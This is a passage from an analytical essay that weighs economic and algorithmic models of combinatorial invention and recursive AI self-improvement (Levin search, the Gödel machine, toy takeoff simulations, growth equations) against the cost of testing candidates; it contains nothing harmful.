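M(t + 1) − M(t) = P × Σ α(i) × C(M(t), i)

Here i is the number of existing goods that go into a new one, and the sum runs over i. C(M, i) is the number of ways to choose i goods out of M, and P × α(i) is the chance that one such choice yields a useful new good. Improving an axe involves one existing good, while the aeroplane combined two, the glider and the petrol engine. The chance of success falls as i rises, and Koppl and colleagues set it at zero when i is above four.

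The equation represents selection only through its fixed probabilities. Koppl and colleagues count only goods worth more than anything else people could have made with the same resources, arguing that nobody has a reason to keep producing anything less valuable. This is a sensible account of which goods survive once made, but it leaves out the work of finding out which are worth keeping. There are about 3.9 million ways to choose four goods from 100, and about 41 billion from 1,000. In the equation, every combination is tried in every period, so an economy with 1,000 goods carries out over 10,000 times as many of these trials as one with 100, without needing more tinkerers. Even the program Arthur and Polak used to evolve adders had to build and check each circuit.

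Without a limit on trials, an explosion is almost unavoidable. *The TAP equation* (Cortês, Kauffman and colleagues, 2022), named for the theory of the adjacent possible, studies a version in which some goods also disappear at each step. If every combination works and nothing disappears, an economy that starts with two goods has 3 after one step, then 7, then 127, then about 10^38. The explosion still comes with lower success rates, but later. It takes 85 steps when one combination in 100 works and about 7,800 when one in 10,000 works.

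The number of goods explodes in a finite time because each new good at least doubles the number of possible combinations, since it can replace a component in anything that was possible before. Each wait for a new good is therefore at most half as long as the last, and infinitely many such waits fit into a finite time. In the case where the explosion takes 85 steps, losing 0.4999% of all goods at every step only delays it to step 686, but if the loss is above 0.5%, the economy dwindles to nothing. *Modelling Singularities in Macroevolution* (2024) mentions related work in which ageing effects prevent the explosion in some cases.

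*Dynamics of a birth–death process based on combinatorial innovation* advises reading "infinity in finite time" as a sudden rise to a very large but finite number, but this still doesn't account for the resources that testing requires. Cortês and colleagues suggest that the number of inventors might limit how many inventions people can generate and test, but leave to future work whether this would moderate the explosion. In the example of the 500 tests, the limit on testing prevents the explosion entirely.

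Koppl and colleagues offer the equation as an explanation of the Industrial Revolution. Other explanations appeal to a special cause, such as English institutions or a new respect for commerce. In the equation, the same tinkering people have done for 200,000 years produces a very long flat stretch and then a sharp rise, which was bound to happen somewhere. Rulers who seize inventions lower P, but this only delays the rise. To compare the equation with history, they made world output depend on M, capital and population, and chose parameter values that roughly reproduce its growth from AD 1 to 2015.

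The fit is decent, but it is a weak test of what the equation assumes about selection. The parameters came from the same history that the model then matches. Koppl and colleagues also took population from historical estimates instead of deriving it. It rose from 170 million to over seven billion, which in their formula multiplies output by about 12 even if technology and capital stay constant. An equation in which people slowly got better at choosing what to try could produce the same curve. Distinguishing the two would require data on how many combinations people tried and how many failed, which can't be inferred from world output. The last hundred years are also hard to reconcile with the equation. *Taking a stab at some psychohistory* observes that output per person has grown at a remarkably constant rate over that period, which fits Weitzman's limit better than an accelerating explosion.

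A model that fits past data well can still predict badly, as Koppl and colleagues acknowledge with an example that counts against their own argument. In 1960, Heinz von Foerster and his colleagues estimated that world population would become infinite on Friday, 13 November 2026. The population growth rate has been falling since about 1970, and that date has now passed.

### The best of a trillion draws

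In the models so far, an idea either works or it doesn't. But the light bulb is valuable mainly as a better source of light than the candle, rather than as a second one. Jones (2021), in *Recipes and Economic Growth*, therefore treats each combination as a random draw from a distribution of quality and asks how good the best draw is.

The answer depends on the tail of the distribution of scores, meaning how quickly high scores become rare. In a thin-tailed distribution, such as the exponential, they become rare very quickly. For an exponential distribution with a mean of 1, the expected best of N draws is about ln N + 0.58. The expected best is therefore about 14.4 for a million draws and 28.2 for a trillion, so a million times as many draws only about doubles the result.

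This looks like very bad news for growth, but Jones proves that the explosion in the number of combinations can offset it. Suppose a recipe can use any selection from the available ingredients, so that n ingredients allow 2^n recipes:

| Ingredients | Possible recipes | Expected quality of the best |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | about 1 million | 14.4 |
| 40 | about 1.1 trillion | 28.3 |
| 80 | about 1.2 × 10^24 | 56.0 |

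The quality of the best recipe doubles each time the number of ingredients doubles. If ingredients double every 30 years, quality does too, and the economy grows at a steady exponential rate. The rate stays steady because the number of candidate recipes grows explosively, which offsets the equally explosive rise in the difficulty of finding improvements.

Somebody still has to find the best recipe. *Taking a stab at some psychohistory* points out that Jones assumes people can sort through all the possibilities for free, then do costly research only on the promising ones. It compares this to the mathematician Henri Poincaré's account of his own work, in which he wrote that useless combinations never even came to mind, as if he were examining only candidates who had already passed an earlier test.

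Jones's steady growth depends heavily on the assumption that sorting recipes uses no resources. Suppose instead that every draw uses resources, and that inventors can make only twice as many draws each time the number of ingredients doubles. The quality of the best recipe then rises from 14.4 to 15.1 at the first doubling, rather than to 28.3. It gains the same 0.7 at every later doubling, so its percentage growth rate falls toward zero. To keep quality doubling, the free sorting has to narrow a million recipes down to a manageable number at first, then a trillion, then 10^24. In the terms of the search-space argument, Jones's steady growth requires a selection mechanism that keeps getting more powerful without using any resources. This is a considerably stronger requirement than the fixed success rate in Weitzman's steady case.

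The conclusions change with a fatter tail. If the chance of a recipe scoring above x is one in x², the best of a million randomly drawn recipes scores around 1,000, and the best of a trillion scores around a million. Inventors who have to test each recipe could then sustain exponential growth by running exponentially more tests. If they could find the best of all combinations without testing each one, growth would be explosive. Jones's theorem applies to any continuous distribution, but it doesn't establish which one describes inventions in general or changes to an AI program. A sceptical argument based on the rarity of good designs therefore also depends on the tail being thin.

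### Predicting which combinations will work

Even if sorting ideas always takes time and effort, AI could help people do it better. *Finding Needles in Haystacks* (Agrawal, McHale and Oettl, 2018) treats AI as a tool for predicting which combinations are worth trying. One of its examples is Atomwise, a system that predicts which of an enormous number of possible molecules might make safe and effective drugs, so that chemists can investigate those first.

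In their model the world's stock of knowledge is A, and a single researcher can draw on A^φ ideas, where φ is between 0 and 1. If φ is 0.5 and there are 10,000 ideas in the world, a researcher can use 100 of them. If there are a million, a researcher can use 1,000, which is a smaller share. The number of combinations within reach is Z = 2^(A^φ), and the number of new ideas per period is

β × L^λ × (Z^θ − 1) ÷ θ

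where L is the number of researchers and λ allows for some of them duplicating each other's work. The remaining two symbols describe selection. β is the general productivity of discovery. θ is the elasticity of discoveries with respect to the number of possible combinations, once that number is large. As θ approaches 0, the last part of the formula becomes the natural logarithm of Z.

A small change in θ has enormous effects, as these values of the last part of the formula show:

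| Ideas a researcher can draw on | θ = 0 | θ = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 69 | 620 |
| 200 | 139 | 20,460 |
| 400 | 277 | about 21 million |

When θ is 0, doubling the number of ideas within reach doubles the number of discoveries. When θ is 0.05, each additional idea eventually raises discoveries by about 3.5%, so discoveries grow exponentially with the number of ideas.

AI could improve any of the three parameters. A higher β speeds up discovery for a while but doesn't change the long-run growth rate, because that rate is λ × n ÷ (1 − φ), where n is the growth rate of the population. Search engines and similar tools that help researchers find existing knowledge raise φ, which raises long-run growth. If the population grows by 1% a year and λ is 1, raising φ from 0.5 to 0.6 increases growth from 2% to 2.5%. A higher θ has the largest effect. If θ stays even slightly above zero, the growth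 rate eventually starts to rise and keeps rising without limit.

Agrawal and colleagues assume that θ does not stay above zero. They expect the search to become too complex for any tool as knowledge grows, so a new AI technology raises θ only for a time and growth then returns to its old rate. They find this assumption appealing because it avoids unbounded growth, which would break any reasonable growth model. Their main forecast, a temporary boost, therefore comes from an assumption they made partly for convenience. They close by suggesting that an economic singularity, if one ever came, would likely result from a change in how society produces knowledge.

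*Taking a stab at some psychohistory* finds their pessimism about the long run convincing. It calculates that 266 ideas have about as many possible combinations as the observable universe has atoms, and the US patent office uses over 150,000 detailed categories of technology. No machine could try every combination of those categories, but a good search doesn't have to, as the example of the forty switches showed. The value of θ depends on whether combinations remain predictable as they grow more intricate, and we can't determine that from the size of the space.

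Agrawal and colleagues give a more helpful interpretation, in which a θ of zero describes an inventor who starts from something that works and changes one component at a time. With 100 ideas, this inventor checks at most 100 neighbouring designs out of 2^100. A positive θ means the inventor can search a larger fraction of the space, which is especially useful where components interact so strongly that small changes are a poor guide. One could measure whether a given AI system has this ability, at least in a narrow field such as drug discovery.

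In later work the same three economists modelled invention as a search in several stages. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (Bazzichi, Riccaboni and Castellacci, 2026) summarises their result that AI can make the search shorter and cheaper by ranking candidates before any costly testing. In a hypothetical example, a laboratory has 10,000 molecules, ten of which work, and can test 100 a year. If it tests them in random order, it needs about 909 tests on average to find one that works, which takes about nine years. If an AI system narrows the list to 100 molecules that include all ten, the laboratory needs about nine tests, or roughly a month. Even a perfect ranking would still require one test.

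The first version of the AI saves nine years, and perfecting it saves only another month. After that, the laboratory can go faster only by testing faster. If one test were a two-year clinical trial, the laboratory could not prove that a drug works in less than two years, even with a perfect ranking. The bottleneck is then testing candidates rather than choosing them, so further optimisation pressure on the choice saves almost no time.

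### How far apart the ideas are

Better prediction can also change which combinations people attempt. Bazzichi and colleagues model firms that choose how far apart the ideas they combine are. Combining ideas from distant fields succeeds less often, but a success adds more knowledge, earns more profit and opens more opportunities for later inventors. In the model, AI performs some share of the research tasks. A larger share raises the chance of success at every distance, and proportionally most for distant combinations, so one might expect firms to choose more distant ones.

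Competition, however, discourages firms from combining distant ideas. A successful firm enjoys a monopoly only until the next innovation displaces its product, and AI helps its rivals innovate faster too. A firm that combines distant ideas is especially exposed because its success attracts more rivals. In the main simulation, firms combine increasingly distant ideas as AI takes over more tasks, until it performs about 80% of them, and then they return to closer ones. With different parameter values, this turning point comes at about 25%, and the growth of knowledge also peaks when AI performs about 70% of tasks. Beyond that level, frequent small advances no longer make up for the loss of large ones.

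So full automation can shrink the distance between the ideas firms recombine, but it doesn't have to. If distant successes opened no more opportunities than nearby ones, more automation would never make firms more cautious. The reversal happens because firms pursue profit. Bazzichi and colleagues show that if each innovation multiplies knowledge by less than about 2.7, society would gain if firms combined somewhat more distant ideas than they choose to. A powerful search can therefore have a poor objective, much like that of the short-sighted inventor who collects only components that are immediately useful.

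The model is weak evidence for or against an explosion. Its main version assumes that the price of AI rises in step with knowledge, which keeps AI's cost constant relative to wages and helps guarantee steady growth. The turning points come from simulations, and nobody has measured them in real firms.

Data on real research are mixed. Bazzichi and colleagues cite a study by Hao and colleagues of scientific papers from 1980 to 2025, which found that scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who did not, while the range of topics shrank by nearly 5%. Productive scientists may take up new tools sooner, so the threefold difference does not measure AI's effect on their output. Hill and Stein, whom Bazzichi and colleagues also cite, found that research shifted towards less explored proteins after the arrival of AlphaFold2, an AI system that predicts the shapes of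 proteins. Basic research increased on proteins whose structure had been unknown, relative to those whose structure scientists already knew.

Patents offer a longer record, and their evidence on distant combinations is mixed. In *The Double-Edged Sword of Recombination in Breakthrough Innovation*, Kaplan and Vakili used software to find patents that introduced new topics into a field. These patents tended to come from searching familiar areas, where a specialist can spot an anomaly, whereas broader recombination was associated with higher economic value. Lee Fleming found in 2001 that unfamiliar combinations produce inventions that are less useful on average but vary more, with more failures and more breakthroughs. That variation helps a searcher who can easily test many candidates and keep the best, but one who can run only a few tests may do better with familiar combinations.

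The clearest measure of how often inventions recombine existing parts comes from chemistry. Teng (2025), in *Innovation through Recombination*, broke patented anti-allergic drugs down into functional groups, the chemical building blocks that determine how a molecule behaves. Of the new drugs from 1990 to 2010, 79% combined known groups in a new way and only 13% contained a group that no earlier drug had used. The share with new groups fell over time, although these drugs were more valuable, judging by how the stock market responded to their patents and how often later patents cited them.

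Teng then built a growth model to match these data. If firms in the model stop recombining known groups, growth falls by 80% at first and to zero in the long run, because new groups become ever harder to find. This supports Weitzman's starting point that recombination can sustain growth when new building blocks are scarce, at least in one field with fairly simple molecules. The result is much weaker evidence about his limit on processing. Chemists may screen millions of molecules to find a few that pass, and companies usually patent only those few, so the patents don't show how many combinations failed or how many promising ones nobody had time to test.

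## What changes when the searcher improves its own search?

In the growth models of the last section, the economist sets the quality of selection. The models in this section search for a better searcher, so each success changes how the next search works. Yampolskiy (2015), in *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*, describes this as a system that gets better at getting better. Some of these models improve extremely quickly because the modeller assumes either that better searchers can be recognised accurately without using any resources, or that they are easy to reach in the search space. Both assumptions may be false for real AI research.

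### Levin's universal search

Suppose two methods can solve a problem and you don't know which is faster. *Optimal Ordered Problem Solver* mentions planning programs in which a wrong guess slows the search by a factor of 10,000 or more. If the computer instead runs both methods side by side, each at half speed, it needs at most twice as long as the faster one would need alone.

In 1973 the computer scientist Leonid Levin extended this idea from two methods to all possible programs. As *Algorithmic Information Theory* explains, a program that is l bits long gets a share of 2^−l of the computing time, so each extra bit halves the share. *A Variation of Levin Search for All Well-Defined Problems* (2017) sets the method out in rounds. The time budget doubles each round, every program that is short enough runs for its share, and the search stops when one of them produces an answer that passes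 the test. If the shortest suitable program has l bits and needs T steps, the search takes roughly

2^l × T steps.

A computer that performs a billion steps a second will take about 18 minutes to find a 30-bit program that runs for 1,000 steps. It will take about 36 years to find a 50-bit program that runs just as long, because 20 more bits make the search about a million times longer.

*How do humans succeed in tasks like proving Fermat's Theorem* (Levin, 2022) uses the same idea to measure how hard an answer is to find. Each program that produces the answer is scored by adding its length in bits to the base-2 logarithm of its running time, and the lowest score is the answer's difficulty. Unlike Yudkowsky's optimisation power, this measure includes running time. It also applies to single problems, such as finding a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, rather than finding proofs in general.

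Levin search assumes only that good programs are short and that checking an answer is quick. On problems of that kind, no other method can beat it by more than a constant factor. A self-improving searcher could therefore only reduce this constant, but the resulting speedup could still be very large. Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, says the constant is typically far more than 10^1000.

Levin doubts that the constant factor in universal search has to be so large. The factor depends on the programming language, since each wasted bit in a program doubles the search time. A language that expressed every useful program in 20 fewer bits would make the search about a million times faster. He points out that human brains evolved for jumping in trees, yet people have proved Fermat's theorem. He therefore suspects that brains contain an efficient general method of guessing, though he admits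 this is only a feeling. Formally, he asks whether every search algorithm can be made ten times faster on some infinite set of problems, or whether there is a "perfect" one that can't. If there is a perfect one, improvements to general-purpose search eventually run out on any given computer. If there isn't, further speed-ups always exist, but they may be very hard to find.

Levin search starts each problem from scratch, whereas the Optimal Ordered Problem Solver stores its earlier solutions and reuses them. It uses half its time to test programs that extend its most recent solution and half to test new programs, which can also call earlier solutions. Suppose a program needs 60 bits from scratch but only 25 if it can use an earlier solution. The search is then about 34 billion times shorter. Schmidhuber says that dividing the time this way slows the search by a factor of at most eight, so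 it is still over four billion times shorter. Reusing solutions doesn't change the test that candidates have to pass.

### The Gödel machine

However much it remembers, Levin search cannot alter its own procedure, which is therefore a protected level in Yudkowsky's sense. Schmidhuber designed the Gödel machine to have no protected level in its software. It works as follows:

1. The machine starts with a program for its task, which may be mediocre, and a program that searches for proofs.
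2. It holds a list of axioms about itself and its situation. They describe how each instruction changes its memory, what each operation costs, its own starting code, what it may assume about its environment and what it should maximise, which Schmidhuber calls utility. The self-description isn't circular, because a program can contain instructions for printing itself.
3. The proof searcher runs a version of Levin search over programs that write proofs. Such a program can add only axioms, valid deductions and direct readings of the machine's memory, so it can't slip in a false step. It can also propose a rewrite of the machine's code.
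4. The search continues until it proves a target theorem about a proposed rewrite.
5. The machine then runs the rewrite, which may replace any of the software, including the proof searcher.

The target theorem says that, at a stated time t,

expected utility if the machine switches at t > expected utility if it does not.

The value of not switching includes the gains from any rewrite the machine might find later. Suppose the machine has 1,000 hours left and earns 10 points an hour. A rewrite would raise this to 11 points an hour but delete the proof searcher. Switching now would earn 11,000 points, compared with 10,000 if the machine never changed. But if the proof searcher would find a rewrite worth 15 points an hour after ten more hours, waiting would earn 14,950. The claim that switching now is better than waiting is then false, and a machine with correct axioms will never prove it.

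Schmidhuber concludes that every rewrite the machine makes is globally optimal, meaning the machine does better by making it than by waiting for any alternative. This is a strong guarantee about quality, but it doesn't cover speed. The machine may take an astronomically long time to find its first provable rewrite, or there may not be one. A rewrite also needn't make the machine more intelligent. If pressing a lever forever brings the most reward, the machine may delete most of its software, including the proof searcher, to press faster.

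### Why proof is a demanding test

Kurt Gödel showed that any consistent set of axioms rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. A Gödel machine must therefore ignore some rewrites that are improvements. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) proves a related limit, that no program can both give an answer for every update and accept exactly the updates that are improvements.

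Search time is probably the more serious obstacle. The machine has to find its first improvement with its original proof searcher, and the search time doubles with each extra bit in the program that writes the proof. If that program has 100 bits, finding it takes about 10^30 times as long as running it. Schmidhuber suggests that it may be easy to prove the benefit of doubling the speed of part of the proof searcher. But even if the whole search ran twice as fast, it would reach programs only one bit longer in the same time. If each further doubling needed a proof-writing program two bits longer than the last, each would take twice as long to find as the one before, which is a small-scale example of the strong reading of the search-space argument. To keep the search time constant, each improvement would have to make the search four times as fast.

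The axioms are another difficulty. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) notes that a Gödel machine needs complete knowledge of itself. The no-free-lunch theorem shows that it also needs assumptions about its environment. Schmidhuber allows the axioms to describe uncertainty, so the machine can prove that a rewrite is better on average. Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025) point out in *Statistical Gödel Machines* that such proofs are hard to obtain for learning systems evaluated through noisy observations. Their method accepts changes on statistical evidence instead, balancing the effort of checking against the risks of accepting a bad change and missing a good one.

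Engineers routinely adopt changes that they have tested but can't prove to be better. BASF, for example, used Mittasch's catalyst for many years before anyone could properly explain how it worked. Schmidhuber's answer, that humans can't do much either if no proof exists that a rewrite is useful, is therefore unconvincing.

Proof can cover cases that nobody could test. If the goal is to do well over a whole lifetime, for example, trying out one strategy uses up the lifetime. *From Grind to Grasp* (Sunehag, 2026) analyses a simpler case, a long row of cells that each hold a 0 or a 1. At every step, each cell becomes 1 if it differs from its right-hand neighbour and 0 if they match. Working out one cell's value after 1,024 steps takes 524,800 updates by simulation. A shortcut is to compare the starting values of that cell and the one 1,024 places to its right, because the answer is 1 if they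 differed and 0 if they matched. Checking this answer by simulation would take all the updates that the shortcut avoids, but a system that had proved the rule could use it without checking.

Later designs have mostly given up this advantage for a test they can pass. *Beyond Fixed Representations* (2026) lists several successors, such as the Darwin Gödel Machine, that still modify themselves but replace proof with measured or learned improvement.

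### Wang's logarithmic search

Wang (2018), in *A Formulation of Recursive Self-Improvement and Its Possible Efficiency*, replaces proof with a score. There is a finite set of programs, one of which is best. At each step the current program proposes another program at random, with its own fixed probabilities, and the system switches if the proposal has a better score. A program's score is the average number of steps the system needs to reach the best program from there, so a lower score is better. Wang gives an example with four programs:

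| Current program | Chance of proposing 1, 2, 3 and 4 | Average steps to reach program 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (the best) | 97%, 1%, 1%, 1% | 0 |
| 2 | 75%, 0%, 25%, 0% | 1.33 |
| 3 | 25%, 25%, 25%, 25% | 2.67 |
| 4 | 0%, 58%, 0%, 42% | 3.06 |

Program 3 searches blindly. On its own, it would need four steps on average to reach program 1. But it sometimes hands over to program 2, which is better at proposing program 1, and this cuts the average to 2.67. Program 4 can never propose program 1 itself, but it does nearly as well because it often proposes program 2.

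Wang then simulated sets of up to 2^20 programs, about a million. One program, the blind one, proposed all the others with equal probability. Each of the rest proposed between 10 and 100 programs, which Wang chose at random. When the search started from the blind program, the average number of steps needed to reach the best program grew in proportion to the logarithm of the number of programs. Doubling the number of programs therefore added a roughly constant number of steps, whereas it would double the length of a blind search. The system reached the best program in all 100 runs with the largest set.

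Two assumptions explain most of this result. First, the random lists make every program easy to reach. Each program makes 55 proposals on average, so a chain of four proposals can lead to as many as nine million programs, more than the whole set contains. Second, a roughly constant share of programs scored better than the blind program, however large the set was, so it found its first improvement easily. In reality, weak designers probably propose mostly weak designs.

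The other assumption is the score, which measures exactly how far the system still has to go. Wang computes it in advance by working backwards from the best program, which requires knowing which program that is and what every program would propose. This is like finding the right setting of the forty switches by brute force and then installing a lamp for each switch. The search that follows is fast, but Wang acknowledges that computing the score takes longer than trying every program.

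Wang suggests scoring programs on design tasks whose results a computer can check. He leaves open how well the system would work if the scores were noisy, biased or inconsistent.

### niplav's landscapes

A better searcher might also look further. niplav (2020), in *An Exploratory Toy AI Takeoff Model*, simulated this on a grid. Each point represents an algorithm and has a value for its intelligence, from 0 to about 256. At every step the simulation does three things:

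- It increases computing resources by 0.1%, whatever the search achieves, and multiplies the current algorithm's value by the total growth in resources so far.
- It moves to the best neighbouring point if that is an improvement.
- It examines a whole block of points around the current one and moves to the best.

The number of points in the block grows with the square of the algorithm's intelligence, a choice that niplav calls pretty much arbitrary. In one dimension, an algorithm with an intelligence of 10 searches 100 points on either side, and one with an intelligence of 100 searches 10,000. Each algorithm examines its whole block in a single step, so searching 100 times as many points takes no longer.

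niplav filled the grids with a method that computer programmers use to draw artificial mountains. Nearby points therefore have similar values, and there are relatively few abrupt peaks. There were 14 grids with between one and eight dimensions, the largest with 43 million points, and niplav ran the simulation once on each for 2,048 steps. In nine runs, intelligence jumped at least once after the first step. Four of these had one jump, four had two and one had three. In a four-dimensional run, the second jump made the system about 16 times as intelligent.

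niplav suggests that jumps are more common, later and larger in bigger spaces. The five runs without a later jump did take place on the five smallest grids. This is partly a result of the search rule, because an algorithm with an intelligence of 128 can see 16,384 points in each direction, which is the whole of the two smallest grids. The evidence on dimensions is weaker, since the jumps in the eight-dimensional run came early and were only of medium size.

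The jumps happen when the system is on a local peak and its search range slowly widens until it includes a higher one. Moving there widens the range again, which may reveal another peak. But the slow widening comes entirely from the extra computing resources. If these stopped growing, a system on the highest peak in range would stay there forever. The later jumps are therefore not self-sustaining acceleration. They also stop eventually, because the system runs out of higher peaks. In one three-dimensional run, the value rose from 11 to 246 within three steps and then stayed at 246.

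niplav later commented that they no longer really endorsed the post. The simulated values were much too evenly spread, since most possible minds are useless and a few are very good. A branching tree would also represent the space of programs better than a grid. niplav also marked one of the runs with two jumps as probably invalid. The simulation shows that a smooth increase in resources can produce sudden gains, but not how likely this is for real AI.

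### Sunehag's test

None of these models provides a way to tell whether a real system is improving its own search. Sunehag, a researcher at Google DeepMind, proposes one that counts the work each improvement takes. A system shows recursive gain if it helps to produce a successor and the successor meets one of two conditions:

- It can make a comparable further improvement with less work.
- It can make a larger improvement with the same work and information.

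Recursive self-improvement requires such gains to continue from one generation to the next.

The size of an improvement is relative to the system that makes it. The level 101 designer in antigonus's example therefore fails the test, because its next step took longer than its maker's step did.

Sunehag gives an example that passes. A catalogue lists all 16 four-digit binary words in a jumbled order. To find 0000, the searcher splits the list by first digit, splits the half that begins with 0 by second digit, and so on, keeping every group. A later search for 1000 can start from the words beginning with 1, which the first search set aside. Each round also makes two more words quick to find:

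| Round | Digits read from the catalogue | Instructions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 735 |
| 2 | 14 | 598 |
| 3 | 6 | 525 |
| 4 | 2 | 484 |

Undoing the first split of any round makes the next round take as many instructions as that round did, so the whole saving comes from the index. The saving shrinks from 137 instructions to 73 and then 41 because each round's first split divides a group half as large as the one before (16 words, then 8, then 4). Sunehag also ordered the requests so that each search could use the previous one.

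Such gains are limited. If an improvement of a certain size takes 735 instructions, that number can fall at most 734 times, because each reduction saves at least one instruction and the work can't fall to zero. A longer run of gains needs larger improvements. Because every round takes at least one instruction, a computer of fixed speed also can't complete infinitely many rounds of improvement in a finite time.

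Sunehag compares AI systems that succeed only some of the time by the work they need to reach a given reliability. A system that succeeds in one attempt out of ten needs 22 attempts for a 90% chance of at least one success, while one that succeeds in four out of ten needs five. The successor can therefore pass the test by making better proposals, even if the check on each one stays the same.

A search may also succeed without making the next one easier. Sunehag calls success through a great deal of work "grind". In September 2026, OpenAI used about 10,000 AI agents and 130 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) over 88 hours to prove that a version of the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow can break down in finite time. We can't tell from the amount of computation whether this was recursive gain. That depends on whether the next comparable proof needs fewer than 130 billion tokens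 because of what the system kept from this one.

### Faster progress from more work

Progress can speed up in calendar time even if each improvement takes more work than the last. Suppose a laboratory can provide 1,000 researcher-hours and a million chip-hours a week, and the two kinds of work can go on at the same time. AI agents gradually take over from the researchers:

| Improvement | Researcher-hours | Chip-hours | Time taken |
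|---|---|---|---|
| First | 10,000 | 2 million | 10 weeks |
| Second | 4,000 | 4 million | 4 weeks |
| Third | 1,000 | 8 million | 8 weeks |

The second improvement takes less than half the time, because researchers were the bottleneck and this improvement needs fewer of them. But it uses twice as much computing, so the laboratory fails the test if machine work counts. By the third improvement, chips are the bottleneck and progress slows again. The laboratory could make the third improvement in four weeks by doubling its supply of chips, but the extra chips would be an outside input, so the acceleration would not be self-sustaining.

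Sunehag counts human effort and machine computation separately because a laboratory that reports only how much time its researchers save will appear to pass the test. Work done outside the laboratory can also hide the difference. According to Sunehag, the code-sharing site GitHub recorded 7.38 billion code changes in September 2026, more than five times as many as a year earlier. AI companies train new models partly on selected public code, so their progress may speed up because more work goes into each model.

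### What the models assume

The models differ mainly in how they recognise a better searcher and what makes one easy to find:

| Model | How it recognises a better candidate | What makes good candidates easy to find | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Levin search | A quick test of the answer | They are short programs | Time doubles with each extra bit |
| Gödel machine | A proof | They have proofs that short programs can write | Every switch is an improvement, but there may be none |
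| Wang | An exact score, computed in advance | A few proposals can lead anywhere | Steps grow with the logarithm of the space |
| niplav | A free reading of each algorithm's intelligence | Nearby algorithms are similar | Sudden jumps, then a plateau |
| Sunehag's catalogue | A direct match with the requested word | Earlier searches have sorted the list | Work falls by less each round |

The strong reading requires selection itself to improve fast enough to offset the growing difficulty of the search. The three models that show rapid gains are evidence against this requirement if it concerns selection alone. Wang's system makes better proposals, niplav's examines more candidates, and Sunehag's stores how it sorted the list, but each evaluates candidates by the same rule throughout. Only the Gödel machine can replace its own selection mechanism, and nobody knows how quickly it would do so.

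The models better support the broader claim that the search as a whole must improve faster than discoveries become rarer. In Levin search, doubling the speed lets the search reach programs only one bit longer in the same time, and niplav's system stops when there is nothing better within range. But none of the models includes a measurement of how quickly the difficulty rises in real AI research. *From AGI to ASI* says self-improvement might fizzle out because evaluation can't keep up, or might need rapidly growing resources. It suggests looking for regularities in early data that would predict where the improvement levels off.

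### Hall and the bootstrap fallacy

By the early 2000s, many AI researchers thought that self-improving programs would always stall. Hall (2007), in *Self-improving AI*, reports that they called the idea of a machine that improves itself without limit the "bootstrap fallacy". Their evidence was half a century of learning programs that had got stuck at a low level. The best known were Douglas Lenat's AM and Eurisko, which seemed to work well at first and then stopped making progress. Sceptics also argued that a learner needs strong assumptions to learn quickly, and that these assumptions make it less general.

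Hall accepts the record but doesn't conclude from it that such searches must stall. Evolution had the same problem as AM, because every structure it produced enlarged the space of possible next structures. If that were enough to stop a search, evolution would have stalled at single-celled life. Hall infers that some technique keeps reducing the space to search as complexity grows, and that programmers might be able to copy it. This is a reasonable argument that stalling isn't inevitable, but it doesn't show that the search gets faster, and Hall doesn't identify the technique.

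He finds the scientific community the most convincing example of unlimited self-improvement. One scientist may get stuck with the wrong assumptions, but a community can try many and keep those that work. He adds that science and technology have grown exponentially through positive feedback. But they have also used more and more people and equipment, so this growth alone doesn't pass Sunehag's test.

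Hall concluded that self-improvement would take off only when there was a community of AI systems at the level of research scientists, and so would happen more slowly than many people imagined. He expected the first human-level AIs to be secretaries and truck drivers rather than programmers, which now looks badly wrong, since AI writes most of the code at Anthropic. A community may also be easier to assemble than he thought, because a company can run thousands of copies of one system. But Hall's argument depends on the members having different assumptions, and copies start with the same ones.

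## Does better searching outrun the growing difficulty of discovery?

Economists have a standard equation for how better searching and harder problems together affect the rate of progress, and several have recently applied it to AI. In this equation, progress can speed up even as discoveries keep getting harder. Published estimates suggest that AI's feedback loop is too weak for self-sustaining acceleration, but they are so rough that modest changes to the inputs can reverse the result.

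### One equation for the race

The equation comes from a 1995 paper by Charles Jones, the economist whose later model of recipes treats ideas as random draws:

new technology per year = δ × L^λ × A^(1 − β)

L is the number of researchers, A is the level of technology and δ is a constant. For AI, A usually stands for algorithmic efficiency. If A doubles, developers need half as much computing power to train a model of a given ability. Cunningham and colleagues report that better algorithms had cut the training compute needed to match GPT-2, a language model from 2019, 700-fold by 2026.

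λ describes how well researchers work in parallel. If λ is 0.6, doubling their number raises output by only 52%, because some of them duplicate each other's work. β describes how quickly improvements become harder to find. With the same researchers, each doubling of A cuts the percentage growth rate by 24% if β is 0.4, and by 43% if β is 0.8. So if the number of researchers is fixed, any β above zero makes growth slow down.

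*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* shows what changes when AI systems do the research. Suppose they are as good as human researchers and run on a fixed stock of hardware, H. If better algorithms halve the computing power that each one uses, the same hardware can run twice as many, so L = H × A. Putting this into the equation gives

new technology per year = δ × H^λ × A^(1 + λ − β)

Growth accelerates if the exponent of A is above 1, which happens when λ is greater than β. The table sets λ at 0.6 and the first doubling of efficiency at 12 months:

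| β | Exponent | Months for successive doublings | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 1.2 | 12, 10.4, 9.1, 7.9 | infinite within about 93 months |
| 0.6 | 1.0 | 12, 12, 12, 12 | exponential |
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 12, 13.8, 15.8, 18.2 | fading |

By the tenth doubling, the first case takes 3.4 months and the last takes 42, although β differs by only 0.4.

Ord calls this a labour explosion rather than an intelligence explosion, because the AI researchers become more numerous but not more intelligent. He treats it as something of a lower bound, since the researchers could also work on making their successors more intelligent. They also don't get better at choosing what to try, so the first row is another case of acceleration without better selection.

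### What beta leaves out

β squeezes the whole search-space question into one number. Suppose λ is 1, so that researchers never duplicate each other's work. Each doubling of efficiency then takes 2^β times as much work as the one before, which is 32% more if β is 0.4 and twice as much if β is 1. Kruel's distance between discoveries is a claim about this number. So is the example of devices with several requirements, in which each extra requirement multiplied the trials needed by ten. If every doubling of efficiency added one such requirement, β would be about 3.3. Since λ is at most 1 in this model, growth would then fade quickly.

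The same β can have different causes. One laboratory may slow down because good designs have become rarer, and another because its tests no longer separate good designs from bad ones. The equation treats both cases alike, although only the second laboratory could recover by improving its tests.

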